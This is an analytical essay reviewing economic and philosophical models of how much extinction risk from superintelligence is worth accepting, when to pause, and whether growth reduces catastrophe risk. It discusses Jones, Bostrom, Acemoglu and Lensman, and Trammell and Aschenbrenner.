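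### Never, or a year later

Jones acknowledges that the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent in his models are "completely made up". The models leave out spending on safety, the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous, and the possibility that growth itself makes catastrophe less likely. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, because if only a tenth die, the survivors can rebuild and have children. On their view, the cutoffs should be lower.

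The missing option to wait matters most for the argument over restraint. The cutoffs apply to a choice between AI now and no AI ever, so they bear on a permanent ban. Someone who would accept a 3 per cent risk in that choice might still prefer to wait a year and take a 2 per cent risk.

Jones's second model can be adapted to this choice. Suppose that AI would raise growth to 10 per cent and that adopting it today carries a 3 per cent risk of extinction. Waiting a year is worth it if the wait reduces the risk by at least the following amount:

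| Assumptions | Reduction in risk that justifies a one-year wait |
|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 0.14 percentage points |
| γ = 2, and AI halves mortality | 0.6 percentage points |
| γ = 1 | 0.7 percentage points |

The growth argument's fourth premise was B > Δp × L. These figures are estimates of B/L, the smallest reduction in risk (Δp) that would make a one-year delay worthwhile. They are much smaller than the cutoffs because a year's delay only postpones the benefits of AI. With γ at 2 and no gain in life expectancy, a one-year pause would only have to cut the risk from 3 per cent to 2.86 per cent to be worthwhile.

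That threshold is low, but a pause might not meet it. A year's pause would not reduce the risk if safety researchers learned nothing useful, and it could increase the risk if a more reckless developer caught up. Still, the figures show that someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can support a pause if they expect the extra time to reduce the risk by a modest amount.

Houlden modelled a six-month pause for safety work. He assumed that AI brings 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. He reported that the pause improves welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause makes the future 3.27 per cent more valuable. When these conditions are not met, he found losses of up to about 0.4 per cent.

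The losses are hard to reconcile with his description of the model. Reworking the model with γ at 2 and a 4 per cent discount rate gives a gain of about 0.2 per cent if the pause achieves the larger reduction, and a loss of only 0.1 per cent if it achieves no reduction.

He then asked how long the best pause would be if the yearly risk fell by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause would cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.6, and a 13-year pause would cut it to 0.27. His original 2024 table recommended no pause unless the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he issued a correction because his code had returned answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The repaired code recommends pauses that the original missed, so the 2024 table overstates the case against pausing.

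Houlden warns against taking his numbers literally. He also says that a pause alone is unlikely to make AI safer, and that it should come with investment in safety research.

### Waiting in order to learn

A pause can also give people time to find out whether the danger is real. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the industries that switched then can't switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to drop chatbots even after discovering that pupils learn less with them.

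Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year is a little reassuring. Suppose the odds are even, and that a disaster, if there is going to be one, has about a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. After ten quiet years, the probability that one is still to come has fallen to 27 per cent, and after twenty years to 12 per cent. An industry should switch as soon as

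extra output now > (yearly chance of disaster) × (chance of being stuck) × (loss if stuck)

Industries that could do little harm therefore switch before the dangerous ones. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that people should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, except perhaps in the early years. First, they assume that the harm is proportional to what the technology can do, so rapid improvement makes a disaster worse. Second, if the future is going to be enormously rich, a slight delay loses only a small part of its total value, while a disaster could lose much more. Andreessen reasons in the opposite direction because larger benefits make delay more harmful, but they also increase how much people stand to lose in a disaster.

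This result doesn't depend on γ, because the people in the model are risk-neutral. It does depend on the harm exceeding the benefit in any industry that gets stuck with the technology, and on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society discovers the dangers at the same speed however many industries have switched. If people learn mainly by using a technology, as supporters of early release argue, delaying its release also delays the learning. But ten years without a disaster from today's chatbots would be little evidence that a superintelligence is safe.

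Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports restricting particular uses of AI more than it supports pausing the training of new systems. They find that unregulated companies adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. A separate tax for each industry could correct this. Where governments can't set such taxes, they may still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk of disaster has fallen.

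### Paying to reduce the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers the safety spending that Jones's first paper left out. It starts from Covid-19, when Americans reduced economic activity by about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year, if the money could remove the whole risk.

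Spending probably couldn't remove all of the risk, so Jones built a model in which it works only partly. In his main case, AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction that people face once, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. Across ten million runs with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the runs it is zero, usually because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Jones places no value on future generations in any of these figures.

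The percentages look far too high, at least in Jones's draft of March 2025. He calculates that people would pay about 60 per cent of one year's income to eliminate all the risk that money can remove. Yet spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of a year's income and removes only two thirds of that risk. He seems to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If both calculations cover ten years, the best amount to spend in his main case is zero.

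A more modest version of Jones's conclusion holds up better. In his slides, he says it would be easy to justify spending $100 billion on AI safety, a third of 1 per cent of American GDP. That is about $300 per American, which would be worth spending if it cut each person's risk of death by one in 34,000, valuing a life at $10 million. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He is probably right if safety researchers can use that much money well, which nobody has yet tested.

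AI companies racing one another have little reason to spend such sums themselves, so Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips that AI runs on and use the money to subsidise safety research. The tax would slow AI development somewhat and make it safer. By the figures above, the loss from a short delay would be small compared with the benefit of even a small reduction in the risk.

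## Longer lives for people now living as a reason for speed

In Jones's model, halving the death rate justified far more risk than extra income did, unless people valued money almost without limit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) leaves out income and asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive if they want to live as long and as well as possible. In most of the cases Bostrom works through, they should want it within a few years, and in some they should want it at once despite a 50 per cent chance that it kills everyone. This surprised many readers because Bostrom had spent two decades making human extinction a subject for serious research.

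### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation he will probably die within months, and if he survives it he may live for many years. Bostrom argues that humanity is in the patient's position because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades. Opponents of superintelligence often compare building it to Russian roulette, which suggests that we would be safe if we didn't build it. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban.

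That is true of each person now alive, but not of humanity. If nobody builds superintelligence, eight billion people will die over the next century or so, and their children and grandchildren will carry on. If somebody builds it and it goes wrong, no one will be left to carry on. Whether this difference matters depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, we count only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, we also count people who will exist only if humanity survives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view without claiming that it is correct. In a note above the forum version, he says he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left that analysis for work that "might never get done".

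### Launching now or never

The simplest model needs two numbers. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy minus the median age. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they lived. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

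(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit is 33 per cent. If it would add ten, roughly the difference that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected rapid AI progress to make for Americans by 2100, the limit is 20 per cent.

Like Jones's cutoffs, these limits compare launching today with never launching. Launching later may be better than either, just as a patient who needs surgery may do well to wait for a more skilled surgeon. When readers took the 97 per cent figure as an acceptable level of risk, Bostrom replied that it is only the point at which a launch stops raising life expectancy, in a model that leaves out a great deal.

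### How long to wait

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, and safety researchers can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by five percentage points. It also means that some people die before the launch and miss their chance at a very long life. In Bostrom's model, 40 years of remaining life become a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, so 2.5 per cent of people die during the wait, and half of them would have died in a launch anyway. Waiting is clearly better. By the time the risk is down to 10 per cent, another year removes only one point of risk while 2.5 per cent of people still die, so it is too late to wait any longer. The best moment to launch comes in between, when the risk has fallen to

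p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and r is the speed at which the risk falls (0.105 for a tenth a year, compounded continuously). This gives a p* of 18.6 per cent. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far from 50 per cent, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has the same figure in its table of waiting times. One other cell in that table seems to be a copying error. When the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years from both 80 and 95 per cent, but the formula gives about 31 years from 95.

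The same model shows what happens to people now alive if the launch comes at other times:

| Launch | Risk that the launch kills everyone | Average years left for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| After 20 years | 6% | 810 |
| After 50 years | 0.3% | 430 |
| Never | none | 40 |

The average falls in the later rows because many of the people it covers have died before the launch. After 50 years, 71 per cent of them have died.

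Long waits make sense in this model only when safety improves at a moderate rate. If researchers could halve the risk every year, the best wait from a starting risk of 50 per cent would be 3.9 years, because the work would soon be done. If they could remove only 1 per cent of the risk each year, launching immediately would be best, because people would die faster than the risk fell.

The weakest number in this calculation is the death rate of one in 40 a year. The average person may have 40 years left, but their chance of dying next year is lower than one in 40, because most people die near the end of those years. At a rate of one in 40, about 200 million people would die each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the population. With that rate in the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 6 per cent instead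 of 19, and the wait from a starting risk of 50 per cent is about 20 years. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, Bostrom's table gives a wait of eight months, while the actual death rate gives about a decade. These longer waits are slightly too long, because people now alive would grow older in the meantime and die at a faster rate. But Bostrom's method overstates the deaths from a short delay about threefold, and most supporters of a pause want a short one.

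The case for speed also depends on the size of the medical gain. If superintelligence would leave people with 60 more years to live instead of 1,400, they should wait until the risk falls to about 6 per cent, even with Bostrom's death rate.

### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Bostrom tests whether other assumptions would change his result, starting with discounting, or caring less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life 23 years from now is worth half a year today. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of 33 and the 40 years to 18, so the limit in the now-or-never choice falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the wait grows only from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years, because people lose more by delaying the launch.

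Bostrom then adds risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so he gives each extra year less value the more years a person already has. He sets the curvature at 0.26, a typical estimate from studies of how patients value extra years. (Jones's γ is the same kind of parameter, but it applies to consumption rather than years of life, so the two values can't be compared.) This lengthens the wait again, to 8.4 years. Stronger aversion would lengthen it further, and nobody has measured how people feel about a choice between 40 years and 1,400.

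Bostrom also considers giving priority to the worst off, which many philosophers think a fair society should do. People who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose from a failed launch and the least time to wait for a safer one, so giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim, which would give a child of ten a stronger claim to more life than a woman of 80. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die of the same disease at 30, and there is only one dose of the drug that could save them, the younger one doesn't seem to deserve it more.

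But the worst off in this argument are the people who would fare worst without superintelligence. If a launch fails, the worst off are instead the children, who die at ten having had very little life. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up with the least would want a later launch than Bostrom suggests.

### Quick to build, slow to deploy

So far the model has assumed that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest between the building of a system capable of superintelligence and its wide release, because researchers could then test the system itself and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away. Researchers cut the risk by 5 per cent a year until it arrives, then at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for another year, after which progress is very slow. If the risk starts at 50 per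 cent, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists.

Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He opposes slowing down now, but wants restraint when commercial pressure to release would be greatest. He doubts that a leading company could hold back alone for long, since its lead is only a few months.

The length of the best pause follows almost directly from his assumptions. The best pause of 1.3 years ends exactly when the fast progress ends. With a starting risk of 5 per cent, the best pause is 3.6 months, exactly the length of the fastest phase. Nobody knows how quickly researchers would learn from a finished system, so these figures illustrate the reasoning, but a government can't use them to decide how long to pause.

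The launch also still has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of the 1.3-year pause. If people could also skip the five years of development, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to do so and launch 1.3 years from now, at a risk of about 26 per cent. In a version where nobody knows the starting risk but researchers can run imperfect safety tests, the average pause lengthens to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls to 17 per cent. The tests help only if whoever controls the system is willing to delay the launch when the system fails them.

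### People who will exist only if humanity survives

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had used the impersonal view and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He estimated that each second's delay in settling our local supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, loses the chance of about 100 trillion lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of that future, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If humanity has a billion good years ahead, one per cent of them is 10 million.

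The two views can be compared using the case above, where the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. On the impersonal view, the deaths of people now alive are still a loss, but a very small part of the total. The main reason to hurry is that something else might destroy humanity first. If, for illustration, all other dangers together have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, the best time to launch is after 38 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 per cent. With no other dangers and a billion years to look forward to, the wait would be about 170 years.

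Bostrom's answer varied between about seven and eleven years depending on discounting, better lives and risk aversion. Counting future people raises it to 38 years or more, under the same assumptions about safety research. The actual death rate also makes a large difference, but the choice of whether to count future people makes the largest, and no evidence about AI or medicine can settle that choice.

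The person-affecting view is attractive because a couple who decide not to have a child have wronged no child, and because it seems odd for the interests of people who may never exist to outweigh those of a man with cancer. But the view also has consequences that most people reject. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that a policy of using up the world's resources would change who meets whom and so who is born. The people left in the ruined world couldn't complain that a different policy would have made them better off, because under that policy they wouldn't have existed. On the person-affecting view, an earlier generation offered Bostrom's gamble should have taken a one-in-five chance of ending the species for the sake of their own long lives.

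A person can give some weight to both views. Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament". Giving even a little weight to the future changes his answer substantially. In the table above, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 takes about a tenth off the expected years of people now alive, but lowers the risk of extinction from 19 per cent to 6.

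### A bet that could kill most people

One reader bases an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the share of the population expected to die. If so, in his simple model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that killing monstrous. At the 19 per cent risk in the worked case, the equivalent is killing about one and a half billion people. The reader adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's bet worse than the massacre, because the survivors of a massacre can have children.

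Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people at random differently from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers are the same. He also pointed out that the massacre would leave some people with enormously long lives and others with none, which many people think is unfair in itself. These are reasonable answers to the claim that the two cases are morally the same. We let people drive, although we would never let a government shoot as many people as die on the roads. But his replies don't address the point about future generations, and a company that launches a system it believes has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing technology to progress.

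In the model, death is also the worst possible outcome. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and concludes that people could tolerate an even higher chance of building one. Some readers concluded instead that people should tolerate less risk, because survivors could spend centuries under a tyranny they can't escape. A miserable life of 1,400 years would cancel out a happy one of the same length, so even a modest chance of such a tyranny could greatly lower the acceptable risk.

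### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery analogy assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Several readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, is to slow ageing within the lifetimes of people now alive. He does work out what would follow if it did. In the scenario where a system capable of superintelligence is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if deaths fell to the rate of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as that system was built. Bostrom writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years if we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years.

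He agreed with his critics that progress against ageing would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline, but said that progress has been slow. That is true, though governments have never spent much on ageing research. Anyone persuaded by the argument about 170,000 deaths a day has at least as good a reason to fund that research as to hurry superintelligence, because ageing research doesn't put the species at risk.

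### What people want, and who decides

The harshest published critique is *Full speed ahead!* by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences and found the paper infuriating. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deny responsibility, since he can defend hurrying and then, when challenged, say he was only describing what follows from one moral view. This is only partly fair. Bostrom restricts the analysis to existing people in his subtitle and writes that it doesn't by itself support any policy. But he opens the abstract by comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery, without adding that the comparison holds only if future people don't count. Häggström also notes that in some cases the paper recommends launching immediately at a 95 per cent risk. Those cases assume that safety research makes no progress and that nobody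 discounts the future. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the paper's recommendation for the same case is never to launch.

Häggström's better objection is that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live, and largely ignores what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after them, and might refuse a longer life for themselves if it came with a substantial chance of human extinction. Bostrom does consider people's love for their families, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because the old want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren and the young want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. Concern for descendants who are not yet born can't cancel out in this way, since those descendants have no wishes that could offset it.

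In the discussion under his paper, Bostrom answered that voters and governments act as if they care mainly about people now alive. They spend far more on present comforts than on preventing climate change, and they leave their debts to later generations. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. The spending record suggests that people would not accept delaying AI for many centuries, but not that they would risk extinction for longer lives.

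Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and building superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, many of whom feel well. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom comes closest to answering this in a reply to a different critic in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says that working out the trade-offs can inform the decision, whoever ought to make it. He also expects that the people who actually decide will not be the most legitimate ones. His reply justifies writing the paper, but it gives no reason to let a few companies decide how much risk to take.

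A rule about consent is also harder to apply than it looks, because delay affects people who never agreed to it either. A 75-year-old with cancer might gladly accept the risk of a launch and his healthy granddaughter might not, but neither has much say in whether it is delayed or goes ahead.

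## Whether economic growth makes catastrophe less likely

In the usual argument for growth, getting richer means accepting some danger to survival. Some defenders of growth deny this trade-off, because they think a society that stops growing is in danger of destruction anyway. If they are right, even someone who cared only about human survival should want growth to continue. Andreessen's "grow or die" suggests that societies without growth decay or turn violent. Economists have a separate argument that people choose to spend more on staying alive as they get richer.

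### Stagnation and sudden loss

The best-known argument that economic stagnation turns people against each other is *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), by the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman. He argued that when incomes rise, most people see that they live better than they used to and care less about whether others are getting ahead. When incomes stop rising, a family can get ahead only by overtaking another, and voters turn against immigrants, minorities and eventually democracy. In his account, long stagnation is enough to cause these reactions, even if incomes never fall.

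Friedman's evidence is mostly narrative history. He matched periods of growth with reform and periods of stagnation with intolerance in the United States since the Civil War, and in Britain, France and Germany. This method has no control group, and the historian decides which years count as growth and which as stagnation. The Great Depression helped bring Hitler to power in Germany but brought the New Deal to America, which Friedman admitted was a large exception. The Ku Klux Klan's revival and America's harshest immigration law both came in the 1920s, when average incomes were mostly rising.

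Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) compared the results of more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of more than 100 financial crises, as they explain in VoxEU's *The political aftermath of financial crises*. In the five years after a crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30 per cent on average, which would take a party from 10 per cent of the vote to 13. Neither ordinary recessions nor severe slumps that didn't involve the banks had a similar effect. Most of the political effects had faded after ten years, according to a summary by Cohen-Setton.

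The economists Markus Brückner and Hans Peter Grüner studied growth rates in 16 European countries between 1970 and 2002 and found that one percentage point less growth was associated with an increase of up to one percentage point in the vote share of far-right and nationalist parties. Slow growth may therefore do some political harm, although they thought extremists were unlikely to win majorities without an extreme fall in growth. Japan is still a peaceful democracy despite growing by only about 1 per cent a year since the early 1990s.

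Research on civil war has also examined sudden losses of income. In 2004, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall to identify changes in income that war could not have caused, in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. They estimated that a five-percentage-point drop in growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by about half. Antonio Ciccone showed in 2011 that this result depended on measuring changes in rainfall instead of its level, and he found no link in newer data. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman then studied export prices across the developing world over five decades. They found that falling prices didn't start new wars, though rising prices helped end existing ones.

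Growth can also fund violence. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that fighting in Colombia increased in coffee districts when coffee prices collapsed, but increased in oil districts when oil prices rose, because there was more to fight over. The world economy grew faster between 1950 and 1970 than in any earlier 20-year period, while the world's stock of nuclear warheads rose from a few hundred to more than 35,000.

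This gives little support to "grow or die" as an argument against a pause. A pause would delay faster growth, but incomes would keep rising at roughly their usual rate in the meantime. Even under a permanent ban, ordinary growth would continue, though it might slow over time. A pause could cause the kind of sudden loss that Funke and colleagues studied if it bankrupted heavily indebted data-centre builders and the losses spread to banks, but an AI boom that collapsed without government intervention could do the same.

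For most of history, incomes barely rose within a lifetime and humanity survived, but it had no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. The economists start from the premise that economic stagnation is more dangerous when people already have the means to destroy themselves.

### How wealth might buy safety

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020), which started this line of research, suggested that we may be living in a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to pay for its own protection. In its model, the risk of catastrophe rises as an economy develops and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some kinds of pollution have followed it. An essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) argues that people who get rich sooner turn to safety sooner, so faster growth lowers the total risk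 over all time, even if it raises the risk in the next few years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the argument with a simpler model. Its main equation is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ is the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible output that people consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous products. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of risk, α measures how fast technology raises it, and β measures how fast sacrifice lowers it.

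With α at 1 and β at 2, the values in the paper's simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the yearly risk if people change nothing. If they instead keep consuming the same amount as before and put all the extra output into safety, x falls by half, which divides the risk by four. Together, the two effects halve the yearly risk. The risk falls only because β is larger than α. If it weren't, nobody would survive in the long run unless people gave up consumption altogether, regardless of how fast the economy grew.

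People must be willing as well as able to buy safety, and they must do so quickly. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent that never falls gives a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a thousand years and near certainty after ten thousand. If the same risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the total risk over all future years is only about 10 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that, when β exceeds α and society chooses its safety spending well, humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if γ, the same parameter as in Jones's models, is greater than 1. When γ is above 1, each further percentage increase in consumption matters less to people as they get richer, while their survival matters as much as ever, so they keep moving money into safety. When γ is exactly 1, the risk still falls, but too slowly for its total over time to be finite.

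This condition makes it hard to use all the economic arguments for AI at once. In Jones's models, growth alone justifies a large risk of extinction only if γ is around 1 or lower. A defender of AI who picks a low γ to justify a large gamble can't also argue that growth will eventually make the world safe, because that requires a higher γ. At a γ of 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, growth still eventually reduces the risk but justifies a much smaller gamble.

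In their simulation, the yearly risk of catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent today, peaks a little below 0.2 per cent about 25 years from now, and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. They chose the starting risk to match a figure that economists often cite but nobody has measured. If all technology jumped ahead by ten years, the simulated chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

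### Yearly risk and one-time risk

That gain comes from spending less time in danger. A stockpile of nuclear weapons might destroy us in any year we have it, so reaching a world where it can't do so sooner lowers the total risk. But if the danger of superintelligence lies in building the first one, doing so in 2030 instead of 2050 might not lower the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call danger that accumulates with time "state risk" and the danger of developing something new "transition risk".

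Suppose that humanity needs 50 years at its present speed to reach a safe level of technology, and that each of those years carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that it must build one technology on the way, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone whenever that happens. Doubling the speed of progress then changes the chance of catastrophe as follows:

| Source of risk | 50 years | 25 years |
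|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk, added up | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| One-time risk | 5% | 5% |
| Both together | 14.0% | 9.6% |
| Both, if haste doubles the one-time risk | – | 14.4% |

Moving faster roughly halves the accumulated yearly risk but doesn't change the one-time risk. If hurrying also makes the builders careless, so that the one-time risk rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the benefit disappears. Stopping permanently just before building the dangerous technology is the safest choice only if the yearly risk is close to zero. Stopping would avoid the one-time risk, but the yearly risk would continue, and after about 76 years the people who stopped would have faced as much total risk as people who built the technology after 50 years.

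A short pause needs a different test. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites a 2021 model by Binder, in which waiting another year is worthwhile if it improves the odds of a safe launch by more than other dangers reduce the odds of surviving that year. In the example above, a year's wait would be worthwhile if it cut the one-time risk from 5 per cent to below 4.8. With the 0.1 per cent yearly risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough, even if the pause delayed every technology, not only AI. Someone who thinks the yearly risk without AI is ten times larger would need a reduction of a full percentage point.

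Trammell and Aschenbrenner also let the danger depend on the speed of progress. In their equation for transition risk, doubling the rate of progress multiplies the risk in each year by 2^ζ. Since the same progress then takes half the time, the total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 0, the total halves; if it is 1, the total stays the same; and if it is 2, the total doubles. Nobody knows ζ for AI. It would be above 1 if releasing models twice as fast left researchers less time to learn from each one before building the next.

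Good policy can make speed safer than these figures suggest, because a society facing more danger at once has more reason to protect itself. In the model, speed can then lower the total risk even when ζ is well above 1. But this applies only after people have started making sacrifices for safety, which happens about 25 years from now in the simulation. It also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at no extra cost. According to the paper, this holds for testing wastewater for new viruses, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

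In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that some positive rate of growth makes catastrophe least likely, and that this rate "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate can be finite if the danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of experiments. The model counts against stopping technology forever, but it doesn't show that AI is now moving slower than the safest speed. Someone who wants a slower pace can accept the whole model and argue that AI is already moving faster than the safest speed.

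### Whether the time of perils ends

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that today's high risk of catastrophe is temporary. People usually think the risk is high now because new technologies are so destructive, but future technologies will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. He considers Aschenbrenner's economic argument one of the best for expecting the risk to fall, but still finds it weak. His first objection was that the 2020 model made risk depend on consumption, whereas AI and engineered viruses are dangerous because of what people know how to do. The 2024 model answers this objection by making risk depend on technology.

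His other objections still apply. More money and staff don't always improve safety, and safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Thorstad has also argued that reducing today's risk has the enormous value many longtermists claim only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The simulation doesn't show that the period would be short. By the paper's formula, the yearly risk eventually falls by 0.4 per cent a year, so it would take about 170 years to halve.

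The model also depends on people making the sacrifices they ought to make. About 60 years after the peak, people in the simulation are giving up at least half of what they could consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that, as of 2020, the world spent around $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this is a large underestimate because it omits the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. In their simplest model, people spend nothing until the peak, so low spending now doesn't refute it. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little even by the standards they use to value their citizens' lives.

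There is some evidence that richer people buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the growth of research on alternative energy. Health care is a favourable example, though, because the patient who pays for it gets most of the benefit. When a country pays to prevent human extinction, nearly all the people it protects live somewhere else. Similarly, rich countries cut the sulphur that was polluting their own cities, but carbon dioxide harms the whole world, and global emissions of it were still rising in the mid-2020s.

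Fear of rivals can also cancel the effect of wealth. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that a state afraid of being conquered will pay for dangerous weapons however much its citizens consume. The governments that built the Cold War arsenals, for example, were getting richer at the time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the balance AI developers strike between speed and safety depends on market structure and institutions. Wealth would have to change those too in order to reduce the risk.

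Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result. They argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting, because growth makes people value safety more even under imperfect governments. Their argument is reasonable for a danger that lasts for centuries, but growth offers little protection against one that arrives within a few years, before growth can change people's priorities.

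### Which technologies come first

Their main result assumes that every technology speeds up together. Suppose instead that a dangerous technology is due in ten years and its remedy in 20, and that each year between the two carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 10 per cent. If all research doubles in speed, the two arrive in five and ten years, and the risk falls to 5 per cent. If only the dangerous technology speeds up, the gap grows to 15 years and the risk to 14 per cent. If only the remedy speeds up, and arrives ten years earlier, there is no gap and no risk. Bostrom has argued since 2002 for changing the order in this way, which he calls differential technological development.

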